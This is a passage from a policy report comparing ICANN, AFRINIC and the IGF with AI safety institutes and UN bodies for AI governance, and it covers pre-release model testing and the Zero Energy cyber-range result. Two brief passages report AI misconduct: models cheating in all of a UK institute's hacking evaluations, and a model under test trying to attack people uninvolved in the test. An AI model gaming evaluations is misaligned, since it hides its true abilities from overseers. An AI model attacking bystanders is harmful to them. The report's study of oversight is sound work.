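The community has used its less drastic powers. It held its first public forum in June 2017 (Digital Watch, *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments*, 2017), and in a January 2025 letter it approved changes to the rules on reconsideration and review (Empowered Community, 2025). At another forum in June 2026, ICANN's chair, Tripti Sinha, said that one of the community's five members had just petitioned to reject a separate board decision. Avri Doria, a former director, said at the same forum that she had taken part in several unsuccessful appeals to the community (ICANN, 2026).

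The Empowered Community seems never to have removed a director, so nobody knows whether its five member bodies, which have different interests, would agree to remove one in a crisis. Acting is especially hard for the address council, because its representative acts only if all five regional address registries agree, according to the NRO's *ICANN Empowered Community*.

The community's right to information also proved weak. In 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the organisation that runs .org to an investment firm for more than $1 billion. The address council asked ICANN for documents on the deal. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* reports that ICANN's lawyer refused because the right covers only financial records and board minutes. The sale failed because the .org contract required ICANN's consent, which the board refused in April 2020 after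 California's attorney general urged it to.

### AFRINIC: a regional body in court

AFRINIC, the regional registry that hands out IP addresses in Africa, is a non-profit company in Mauritius governed by its members. ICANN recognised it in 2005. Its crisis shows what can happen to a technical body that controls something valuable but has weak defences.

The older kind of IP address is scarce, and companies pay tens of dollars for each one. AFRINIC still had some to give out cheaply after the other registries had nearly run out. In 2019 investigators found that millions of addresses had gone missing from its records, allegedly with the help of an insider. AFRINIC then began checking how its members used their addresses.

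One of them was Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles that held more than six million addresses, many of them in use outside Africa. AFRINIC said this use did not match what the company had told it when applying, and in 2021 moved to end the company's membership. Cloud Innovation denied breaking any rule and sued in Mauritius. That July a judge froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts, which left the registry short of money for months.

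Dozens of lawsuits followed. Directors' terms ran out while the court cases delayed elections, and by late 2022 AFRINIC had neither a working board nor a chief executive. In September 2023 a court appointed a receiver, whose main task was to organise an election.

The vote in June 2025 collapsed over a disputed power of attorney, and the receiver annulled it. The next month, Cloud Innovation asked a court to wind up AFRINIC. In September 2025, members elected eight directors in an online vote. This gave AFRINIC its first full board in about three years but did not end the lawsuits.

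ICANN could do little except write letters and go to court itself. Its independent review does not cover IP addresses, and its 2001 criteria for recognising a regional registry had no procedure for withdrawing recognition. The registries began rewriting those criteria in 2024, and their drafts include a procedure for withdrawal.

AFRINIC's staff kept its database working throughout, so networks that already had addresses stayed online. The other registries had mostly given out their older addresses before prices rose, and none of them has faced an attack on this scale, so AFRINIC's troubles don't show that Africans can't run a registry. The courts were partly an obstacle, but members need protection from a registry that treats them unfairly, and a court-appointed receiver organised the election that restored the board. Still, self-government by members worked badly when one member had a great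 deal to lose and could challenge every step in a national court.

### Mok and Bekele on ICANN's record

In early 2026 CircleID published an exchange about whether ICANN offers lessons for AI. Chris McElroy opened it with a list of questions for readers in *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford, answered some of them in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*

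Mok thinks that internet governance is "not perfect, but, hell, it works". He credits the timing, as the internet was becoming commercial, a US government that wanted to hand over the work, and engineers who had thought about how to run it. The system also manages domain names, which have to be unique, and a fee on each name funds it. AI has none of these conditions. Most countries want a choice of AI systems rather than a single one, and companies and governments already dominate the rules. He still concludes that power should be shared from the bottom up.

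Bekele replied in March with *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* on CircleID. She has a direct interest in the argument, since she founded DotConnectAfrica and lost both the domain and the court case. She wrote that more than a dozen companies had filed for independent review since 2012 and spent millions of dollars on legal fees, and that winning often got them nothing. One company won its case and $235,000 in costs but not the domains it had applied for. She concluded that AI needs a new institution that can examine how staff behave, hear all the evidence, and give developing countries a part in writing the rules.

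Mok answered that he had never proposed ICANN as a model for AI. Bekele then quoted a 2024 post in which he had called it a "potential model". Mok agreed with much of her criticism but maintained that civil society had at least been part of ICANN from the beginning, unlike in AI governance. Mok is not neutral either, because he is a trustee of the Internet Society and serves on the committee that nominates ICANN's directors. In May, his *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?* (Mok, 2026) again attributed ICANN's success to unusual circumstances.

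Bekele is right that a successful review does not guarantee a remedy, but her general claim is too strong. ICM got .xxx fourteen months after its ruling, and Amazon got its domain just under three years after its own. Her case does show a gap, since applicants had to give up their right to sue and the panel could only send the application back. But DotConnectAfrica lost because it lacked the support of African governments, which a panel could not provide. Her account of ICANN advising the African Union to oppose her through the GAC makes the process look unfair, but it doesn't show that those governments preferred her application.

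The 2016 reforms met one of her demands by letting panels review staff conduct, though too late to help her. The complaint that cases cost too much is stronger. The .xxx panel cost more than $470,000, excluding each side's legal fees, so review mainly helps those who can afford it.

### Why ICANN has lasted

These bodies have survived their disputes mainly because everyone needs the services they provide. A government that disliked the .xxx domain could block it at home, but leaving the common root zone would have cut its citizens off from part of the internet. Opponents therefore kept arguing inside ICANN or at the UN. AFRINIC survived years without a board because African networks needed its database.

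Contracts gave ICANN an income and a way to enforce its decisions without a treaty. They also let it offer governments something concrete, such as the blocked names in the .amazon agreement.

Routes of appeal mattered because they gave the losers an alternative to leaving or going straight to a national court. Even weak ones were useful. ICANN's board accepted the .xxx ruling, although it was only advisory, because ignoring it would have confirmed what its critics were saying. AFRINIC provided a service everyone needed and had contracts with its members, but its disputes went to the Mauritian courts, and it came close to collapse.

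One case can't show how much each feature contributed. The American government also backed ICANN for its first eighteen years, which discouraged rivals. Of the three features, a new body that tests AI models could most easily copy the appeals procedure, by writing one into its founding rules before any company fails a test. Its hardest task would be to offer something that governments and companies can't do without.

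## Building AI safety institutes that governments rely on

The AI safety institutes already offer governments outside evidence of what the most advanced AI models can do, often before the models are released. Governments find this evidence hard to get elsewhere. But most institutes get access to a model only if its developer agrees. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly released a major model without letting Britain's institute test it first.

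### How an institute tests a model

Britain's AI Security Institute has an American counterpart in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, NIST. They work in roughly this order:

1. The institute and a developer agree on terms, and the developer gives the testers access to the model. This can happen very close to the launch.
2. The developer often removes some of the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. The testers can then see what it would do for someone who had found a way round them.
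3. Testers give the model tasks in fields such as chemistry, biology and hacking. They also attack the safeguards to see how well they hold.
4. The institute sends its results to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before the release.
5. Officials receive the results too. In the United States, specialists from across the government can take part in the tests and give feedback through a joint task force.
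6. The institute publishes some of its findings.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the United States had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased.

A bad test result does not stop a model's release. The American government used export law to halt two Anthropic models in June 2026.

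### Who runs the institutes and who pays

The institutes differ a great deal in size and legal position.

| Institute | Form and resources | How it gets models |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | A research organisation inside a government department, with £60 million a year and more than 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| United States: CAISI | A centre within NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024 | Voluntary agreements with five developers |
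| EU: AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with more than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom do other work on AI | Legal power to demand information and evaluate general-purpose models on the EU market |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Opened in 2024 inside a public technology agency | Developers' consent, or models that anyone can download |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | A university centre that the government opened in 2022 with S$50 million and made its safety institute in 2024 | As in Japan |
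| India: AI Safety Institute | A network of universities and research bodies, announced in January 2025. The safety branch of the national AI programme has about 200 million rupees ($2.5 million) | As in Japan |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | A network of universities and state-backed laboratories, formed in 2025 | No testing powers of its own |

Britain's institute calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, plans to cut the institute's budget from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million, then hold it there until 2029/30 (DSIT 2025). The department describes this as enough to maintain current operations, but inflation will reduce the value of that funding.

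No British law obliges companies to cooperate with the AI Security Institute. The government set up the institute in 2023 but declined to regulate the development of frontier AI (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*), so the institute has relied on agreements. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

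CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the administration's AI plan and instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But its authority covers only models on the EU market, and a company can release a model elsewhere first.

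In China, the body that represents the country in AI safety discussions does not inspect models. Companies have to register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering them to the public. Because the regulator's review covers political content as well as safety, other governments have little reason to adopt its decisions.

### The international network

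Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November, their institutes met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission statement* (2024) names ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and there were none from Latin America. China and India were not among the founders.

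After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name left out "safety", which the American institute had dropped from its own name six months earlier, and this probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

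The network has since worked mainly on how to test models, and it issues no joint verdicts on whether a model is safe. In February 2026 it set out which points its members agreed on and which remained open, as the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes. In July it met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice, according to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

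### What the joint tests found

The members have run three joint exercises that mattered more for their methods than for their scores.

In the first exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They examined its general knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to invent facts missing from a text it was given. It was a trial run in making results from different laboratories comparable.

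Singapore led the second, which began in February 2025. The testers gave two downloadable models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to break the safeguards. Both people and an AI model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language, as did how often the AI grader agreed with the human reviewers. A government whose citizens speak Telugu or Kiswahili therefore can't rely on a test in English.

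The third, published in July 2025, concerned AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The testers mainly wanted to learn how to test agents.

Britain and the United States have cooperated more closely. Under an April 2024 agreement, their institutes share research and access to models, and they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In the American part of the testing, o1 solved 45 percent of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model in the comparison. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability.

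Later British work shows why agreeing on methods is worthwhile. The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that a model's measured ability depends on how much computing power testers let it use, and that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. Two honest institutes with different computing limits, or different ways of detecting cheating, could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

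### Zero Energy, the December 2026 result

Britain's AI Security Institute has built several cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. A full attack on one of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model averaged 16.

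The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company network with strong security and took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help.

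| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its ranges.

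The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI had switched off their hacking safeguards, and the network had no security team on watch. A setup error also gave the attacker a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). So the result doesn't mean that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

It was still useful to governments. OpenAI had given both models its "Critical" rating for hacking, which means a very high level of risk, and the institute concluded that its evidence supported the rating. A government that has only a company's word can't tell whether a rating is too low or inflated for publicity. Britain's cyber security agency responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their defences.

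The result also exposes a problem for the institute. A dozen runs of the test cost a few thousand dollars at these prices, but building a test takes skilled people several months, and this one failed to stop the first strong models tested on it. Henry de Zoete, the Bletchley organiser who is now the institute's chief executive, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If tests keep becoming too easy this quickly, the institute will learn less and less from a fixed budget.

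### Access that others can withdraw

The institute had access to a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November because OpenAI chose to provide it. Two events earlier in the year had shown how easily such access could be lost.

The first was the American export ban of June 2026, which Axios reported also applied to foreign governments. Anthropic had just offered the EU access to its Mythos model after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost that access within days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes doesn't make the United States better prepared for a crisis and weakens the evidence everyone would need in one.

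Then, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of partners. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had not given Britain's institute the model before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public explanation. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, in line with the Trump administration.

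Three weeks later, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would miss out on more models from both companies. Those reports now look partly wrong or out of date, since OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic's refusal may also have been a one-time decision.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects worse. He argues that Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the episode a "worrying precedent" because the British institute has more capacity overall than the American one. If both are right, the institute best able to test American models may not get access to them.

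The EU waited longer but got a better result. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in early September after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released the next version, which ENISA could not access.

### The American order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June deals with access to models for the American government. The full text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a voluntary system:

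1. A developer asks whether its new model is a "covered frontier model". The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The first draft reportedly provided for 90 days, which the administration shortened after lobbying.

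The arrangement may give American agencies earlier access, but it does little for the institutes. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't specify what the government should do with a model during the 30 days, beyond deciding whether it is covered, and that CAISI's own tests may or may not be connected to the new system. They also note that the order never directly mentions testing, although it creates the NSA's classified benchmarks.

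For other countries, the classification matters more than the length of the window. If they hear only that the NSA has judged a model dangerous, allies can't check the method and rivals have no reason to believe the verdict. A British or Japanese tester would get early access only if Washington and the developer selected it as a trusted partner.

### Institutes and ICANN compared

ICANN lasted partly because it ran a service that nobody could easily do without. A company can sell an AI model without any institute's test, so the institutes have no such hold over developers. Developers do get expert testing at public expense, and a result that supports their own risk rating is worth more than the rating alone. This seems to have been enough for OpenAI in November, but it gives a company little reason to submit a model that it expects to do badly.

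Governments need the service more than companies do, because all of them have networks to defend and few could build a Zero Energy of their own. That demand could become the institutes' main source of influence if governments acted on it together.

ICANN can take a domain away from a company that breaks its contract, but the British and American institutes can't penalise a developer that withholds its next model from them. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and copyright, concluded from the Mythos 5.1 episode that such an institute "has no teeth" and that testing should be compulsory. Only the EU has anything comparable to ICANN's sanctions, and its powers come from legislation.

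The institutes are also less independent than ICANN, which keeps government officials off its board. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a ministry, and its job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* promotes its "direct lines" to the prime minister's office. That closeness helps the institute influence British policy, but it also means that other countries have to trust the British government as well as the institute's scientists.

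CAISI's position is harder to defend abroad. It answers to Lutnick, who imposed the export ban on Anthropic's models, and NIST expects its agreements to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". The finding on Kimi K3 may well be correct, but Beijing can easily dismiss it as an American and British verdict on a Chinese competitor.

### How other states could come to accept the findings

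Governments have solved a similar problem for chemicals. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed shared test guidelines and rules for good practice. Each government inspects its own laboratories. A French regulator only has to trust a procedure it helped to write, not an American company or ministry. Each country still decides whether to allow a chemical.

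The network's best-practice document could become the basis of such a procedure for AI. It would need firm rules on how much computing power to allow and how to check for cheating. The institutes can't publish every test, because developers could train their models on the tests and some tests would teach dangerous skills. But they could publish the procedure and share the tests confidentially among themselves.

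Findings would be more convincing if a second institute could repeat them. Britain and the United States did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, so the practical problems can be solved. The main obstacle is permission. An institute's agreement with a company would have to let a partner institute run the same tests, and the June ban showed that the US government would also have to consent to tests of American models.

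Access also has to stop depending on goodwill. An American law would be the surest way to achieve this, but the order of 2 June points in the opposite direction. The other members of the network could use their markets instead, for example by agreeing that their public bodies will buy only models that one of the institutes has tested before release. Britain would have little influence alone, but the EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would add a great deal. Companies might respond by releasing models later in those countries, which would hurt hospitals and businesses there. Limiting the rule to public purchasing would reduce that harm.

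A government must not be able to decide what its own institute reports. A fixed term for the director, a right to publish without a minister's approval, and outside reviewers from other member countries would help. Companies should be able to challenge a result before a panel that took no part in the test, for the same reasons that even weak appeals were useful at ICANN. The institutes' own conduct also needs outside review. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that Britain's institute was testing in July 2026 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. To its credit, the institute disclosed the incident itself.

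Tanner and colleagues report that participants in their July discussion generally wanted independent evaluators in addition to the institutes, and several wanted testing to continue after release. Universities and non-profit laboratories could do some of this work, and other states would trust them more easily than a ministry. But they would need the same access as the institutes, and developers have even less reason to grant it to them.

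China would still be outside all of this. In July 2026 a state-backed academy launched its own initiative in Geneva, inviting organisations around the world to pool their testing resources. If it and the network develop separately, governments may end up with two sets of findings and choose between them by allegiance. As a modest step to prevent this, both sides could test the same downloadable model with the same procedure and publish their results on the same day. Nobody would need a company's permission or an export licence, and both sides could use any difference in the scores to work out which part of the method to discuss.

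## Keeping work going between summits: forums and scientific panels

AI safety institutes can test models all year, but governments also need somewhere to discuss the results between summits. A standing forum can meet this need, and so can a panel of scientists who report on the evidence. The internet summits produced only a forum, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), while the UN has created both for AI.

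### How the IGF works

In paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda, governments gave the Internet Governance Forum twelve tasks, including discussing internet policy, connecting organisations that would not otherwise meet, and drawing attention to new problems. The forum may also make recommendations "where appropriate", but these would bind nobody, and participants don't negotiate texts as summit delegates do.

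The UN appoints an advisory group of about 40 people from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community to choose the programme. Anyone can propose a session. The secretariat received 728 proposals for the 2026 meeting, from workshops to short talks, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), which Wolfgang Kleinwächter wrote for DENIC, the operator of Germany's .de domain.

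The forum's first meeting, in Athens, drew more than a thousand people, and recent ones have drawn several thousand. The host country pays for much of the event. Later meetings have been held in Rio de Janeiro, Hyderabad and Sharm el-Sheikh, among other places. Each move makes it easier for people from the host's region to attend, so the mix of participants changes from year to year. When governments reviewed the forum in 2025, they still wanted more participants from African countries, the least developed countries and small island states.

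Money was a problem for most of the forum's history, because the small secretariat depended on voluntary donations.

The forum's offshoots have grown faster than the yearly meeting. More than 170 national, regional and youth forums now exist, in a majority of UN member states, according to the fourth draft of the UN General Assembly's 2025 review text, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). Local people organise them, and no UN body has to approve their agendas. Other groups, including more than 30 "dynamic coalitions" on particular subjects, also work between the yearly meetings.

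### What the talk has led to

Supporters of the forum often mention internet exchange points, where networks in the same city or country pass traffic directly to each other. Without one, an email between two people in the same town may travel through another continent, which is slower and costs more. At the IGF, engineers could explain to officials from other countries how they had set up exchange points, and in 2015 one of the forum's working groups published a guide to the conditions exchange points need.

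But Kenya had opened its internet exchange point in 2000, six years before the IGF first met, and organisations such as the Internet Society were training engineers throughout this period. The forum probably helped spread the idea among officials, but it can't be credited with the exchange points themselves.

Some effects of the summits are easier to trace through organisations. Jimson Olufuye told the General Assembly in December 2025 that WSIS had inspired the Africa ICT Alliance, an association of technology companies whose advisory council he chairs. It began in six countries in 2012 and now works in more than 40. This is his account of his own group, taken from Digital Watch's record of the debate, *Afternoon session* (2025). He also credited Nigeria with sending Africa's first truly multistakeholder delegation to the Assembly.

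Critics call the IGF a talking shop. CircleID's *Internet governance in 2026* argues that permanent status has not given the forum authority, and that it has become a place for dialogue and legitimation where nobody sets the agenda or decides anything. The history of the root zone supports this complaint. Washington gave up its control by letting a contract expire. Twenty years of discussion had not settled the question of state oversight of names and addresses, and Russia planned to raise it again at an ITU conference in November 2026.

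The usual explanation is that rival governments kept attending the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) because it had no text to negotiate. The IGF met in Baku in November 2012, a month before the Dubai conference split the members of the International Telecommunication Union. Governments from both camps attended, and both camps returned the next year. Because the IGF held no votes, neither camp had a reason to walk out.

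That explains attendance better than usefulness, since there is little reason to avoid a meeting that can't hurt you. The lack of a text also didn't remove every conflict. At Sharm el-Sheikh in 2009, UN security staff took down a banner for a book on internet censorship because it mentioned China's "Great Firewall".

The forum has been most useful to people who had no other way into the subject, such as regulators from small countries or local campaigners. Governments that already had an ambassador and a position could talk there, but the forum seldom changed what they asked for elsewhere.

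### Renewing the forum in 2010 and 2015

The Tunis Agenda gave the IGF five years and asked the UN Secretary-General to consult its participants on whether it should continue. At the consultation in Sharm el-Sheikh, most speakers wanted to keep the forum, but China argued that it could not deal with American control of the internet's central resources and should not continue without reform. In December 2010 the General Assembly extended it for another five years. A UN working group then spent two years on improvements, such as clearer results and steadier funding.

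The ten-year review of WSIS ended on 16 December 2015 with Resolution 70/125, in which governments extended the forum for ten years and asked for another review in 2025. They also set up the second working group on enhanced cooperation, which later failed, and described the management of the internet as both "multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder", much as governments had in Geneva in 2003.

These renewals gave critics a regular chance to demand reforms. But a secretariat that may close in a few years finds it hard to recruit staff or ask donors for long commitments, and each deadline turned discussion of the forum's work into negotiation over whether it should continue.

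### The WSIS review of 2025

The 2025 review took about nine months. Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, describes how the text developed:

1. In April 2025 the ambassadors of Kenya and Albania, Ekitela Lokaale and Suela Janina, took charge of the negotiations.
2. They consulted people outside government at the IGF in Norway, the WSIS Forum in Geneva and elsewhere, and published a first draft on 29 August.
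3. They issued a revised draft on 7 November, and more followed.
4. They put the third revision under a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless a government objects before the deadline. Governments objected to several dozen paragraphs.
5. The fourth revision, dated 13 December, was meant as a compromise but met the same fate.
6. The President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, intervened, and governments adopted a text without a vote on 17 December.

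Adoption by consensus meant that no government called a vote. Many of them then stated what they disliked, as Digital Watch records.

| Subject | What governments objected to |
|---|---|
| Sanctions | The G77 and China, a group of developing countries, found the wording against unilateral sanctions too weak. The United States and Ukraine defended sanctions |
| Duties of rich countries | The G77 and China regretted that the text left out "common but differentiated responsibilities", the idea that richer countries should carry more of the burden |
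| Gender and health | Saudi Arabia objected to references to sexual and reproductive health, and Argentina to the focus on gender. Nigeria said it would interpret such terms under its own laws |
| Human rights | Iran said they went beyond the purpose of WSIS |
| UN role in technology | The United States opposed references to the Global Digital Compact and the UN Scientific Panel on AI |
| Procedure | India, Israel and Iran complained that the negotiations lacked transparency |

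Afnic praised the review for its openness, which seems to contradict the last row. Both views can be right, because the two ambassadors consulted widely for months, while governments settled the final wording among themselves in a few days. An organiser who wants to keep the goodwill earned in the consultation should leave more time for agreeing the final wording.

The role of governments in the IGF was one of the more delicate points. In the fourth draft, negotiators asked the forum to work on "establishing a segment" for dialogue among governments, open to everyone. The adopted version calls for "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". The word "segment" suggested a separate meeting within the forum, which some people feared would eventually start to negotiate.

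Governments made the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) permanent, with a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. They asked the Secretary-General to propose, by September 2026, a way to fund it sustainably. The UN secretariat estimated that carrying out the whole agreement would cost $1,429,100. The department would get $1,266,400 of that, partly to fund six posts. The secretariat warned that the money depended on the UN having enough cash.

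Rosas (2025), in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, called the result "a significant victory" and said the forum could now plan for the long term. Rosas works for the Internet Society, which had campaigned for that result. The forum does benefit from no longer needing its mandate renewed every few years, but permanent bodies can also decline with little notice. The next full review of WSIS is not until 2035, and governments could lose interest before then, though the Secretary-General must report on progress every two years.

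### Reforms to the IGF in 2026

In April 2026 a group of experts met in New York to discuss what a permanent forum should do differently. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) summarises their 68 recommendations, which the IGF's secretariat published in May. The experts want the forum to plan several years ahead and produce results that policymakers can use, without becoming a place for negotiations.

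The secretariat had asked for ideas on priorities and received more than 60, which led to four subjects: AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and infrastructure. Each subject will have a "policy network" that works all year, and these networks will replace the forum's earlier networks and best practice groups. The experts advised against a separate track for governments and suggested building a "Government Dialogue" out of the ministerial events that host countries already organise.

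A new advisory group took office the same month under Jennifer Chung, vice-president of the company that runs the .asia domain. She had helped lead the sounding board during the 2025 review. When the group met in Nairobi in June, Kenya proposed "Governing the Future of Intelligence" as the theme for the next forum. Some members thought "governing" gave too much weight to governments, and others pointed out that "intelligence" also means spying.

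The forum will meet in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. This will be the first test of the reforms, though the four networks will have had little time to produce anything.

### From the Global Digital Compact to the Global Dialogue

The AI bodies came out of a different UN process. In September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding set of commitments on digital technology. In it, they recognised the IGF as the main place for everyone with a stake in the internet to discuss its governance, and called for a yearly dialogue and a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created both by consensus in Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

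The UN therefore has two sets of promises about digital technology, one from WSIS and one from the compact, each reviewed separately. In April 2026 its agencies presented a joint plan to keep the two from duplicating each other.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days, alongside other UN events in Geneva or New York. Its subjects include open-source AI and ways to make different national rules work together, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* notes that military uses of AI are outside the Dialogue's mandate.

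Like the IGF, the Dialogue brings governments together with everyone else and can't make binding decisions, but governments have more weight in it. Its chairs are ambassadors who change every year, so it has nothing like the IGF's advisory group to carry experience from one meeting to the next.

### What came out of the first Dialogue

After six months of consultations, the Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva over two days, 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the co-chairs' figures of more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Some of the higher counts may include people who registered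 but did not attend. By either country count, more countries took part in this session than had signed AI summit declarations after four summits.

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI could do much for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build skills as well as access.
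- Unequal computing power, data and expertise decide which countries benefit, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to work together.

Governments could agree to these points without changing anything they do. Even the agreement on human rights may be weaker than it looks. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the G77 and China, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The omission doesn't mean that the G77 and China opposed this, but it suggests that the co-chairs treated points nobody had contradicted as points of agreement.

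The co-chairs admitted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij, a researcher at New York University, attributes this to the Dialogue's inclusion of every country, which makes the forum legitimate but makes agreement on anything specific harder.

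De Mooij thinks child protection stood out among the recurring themes. Tanner and colleagues report that G7 leaders had already made commitments on it in June, such as matching a chatbot's language to a child's age, so it is a sensible place to start. But it is a very different problem from the loss of control over advanced systems that worried governments at Bletchley Park.

### How the UN chose its scientists

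More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places on the UN Scientific Panel. The Secretary-General proposed a list, and in February 2026 the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained, which DENIC links to the appointment of Andrei Neznamov, who directs AI research at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank.

The American vote was consistent with its position at the WSIS review two months earlier, when the US delegate objected to the mention of the panel but let the text through. This time there was a list of names to vote on, and the United States wanted its opposition on record. The mandate is still wide, with two votes against out of 193 members, but one of those votes came from the leading AI power.

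The panel's members serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs it with Maria Ressa. Seven members come from Africa. According to DENIC, Ressa is the only one with a background in internet governance, having helped lead the IGF. In May 2026 EuroDIG, a yearly European meeting on internet governance, proposed that the panel and the IGF's advisory group exchange non-voting representatives. The advisory group postponed the discussion.

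### The panel's first reports

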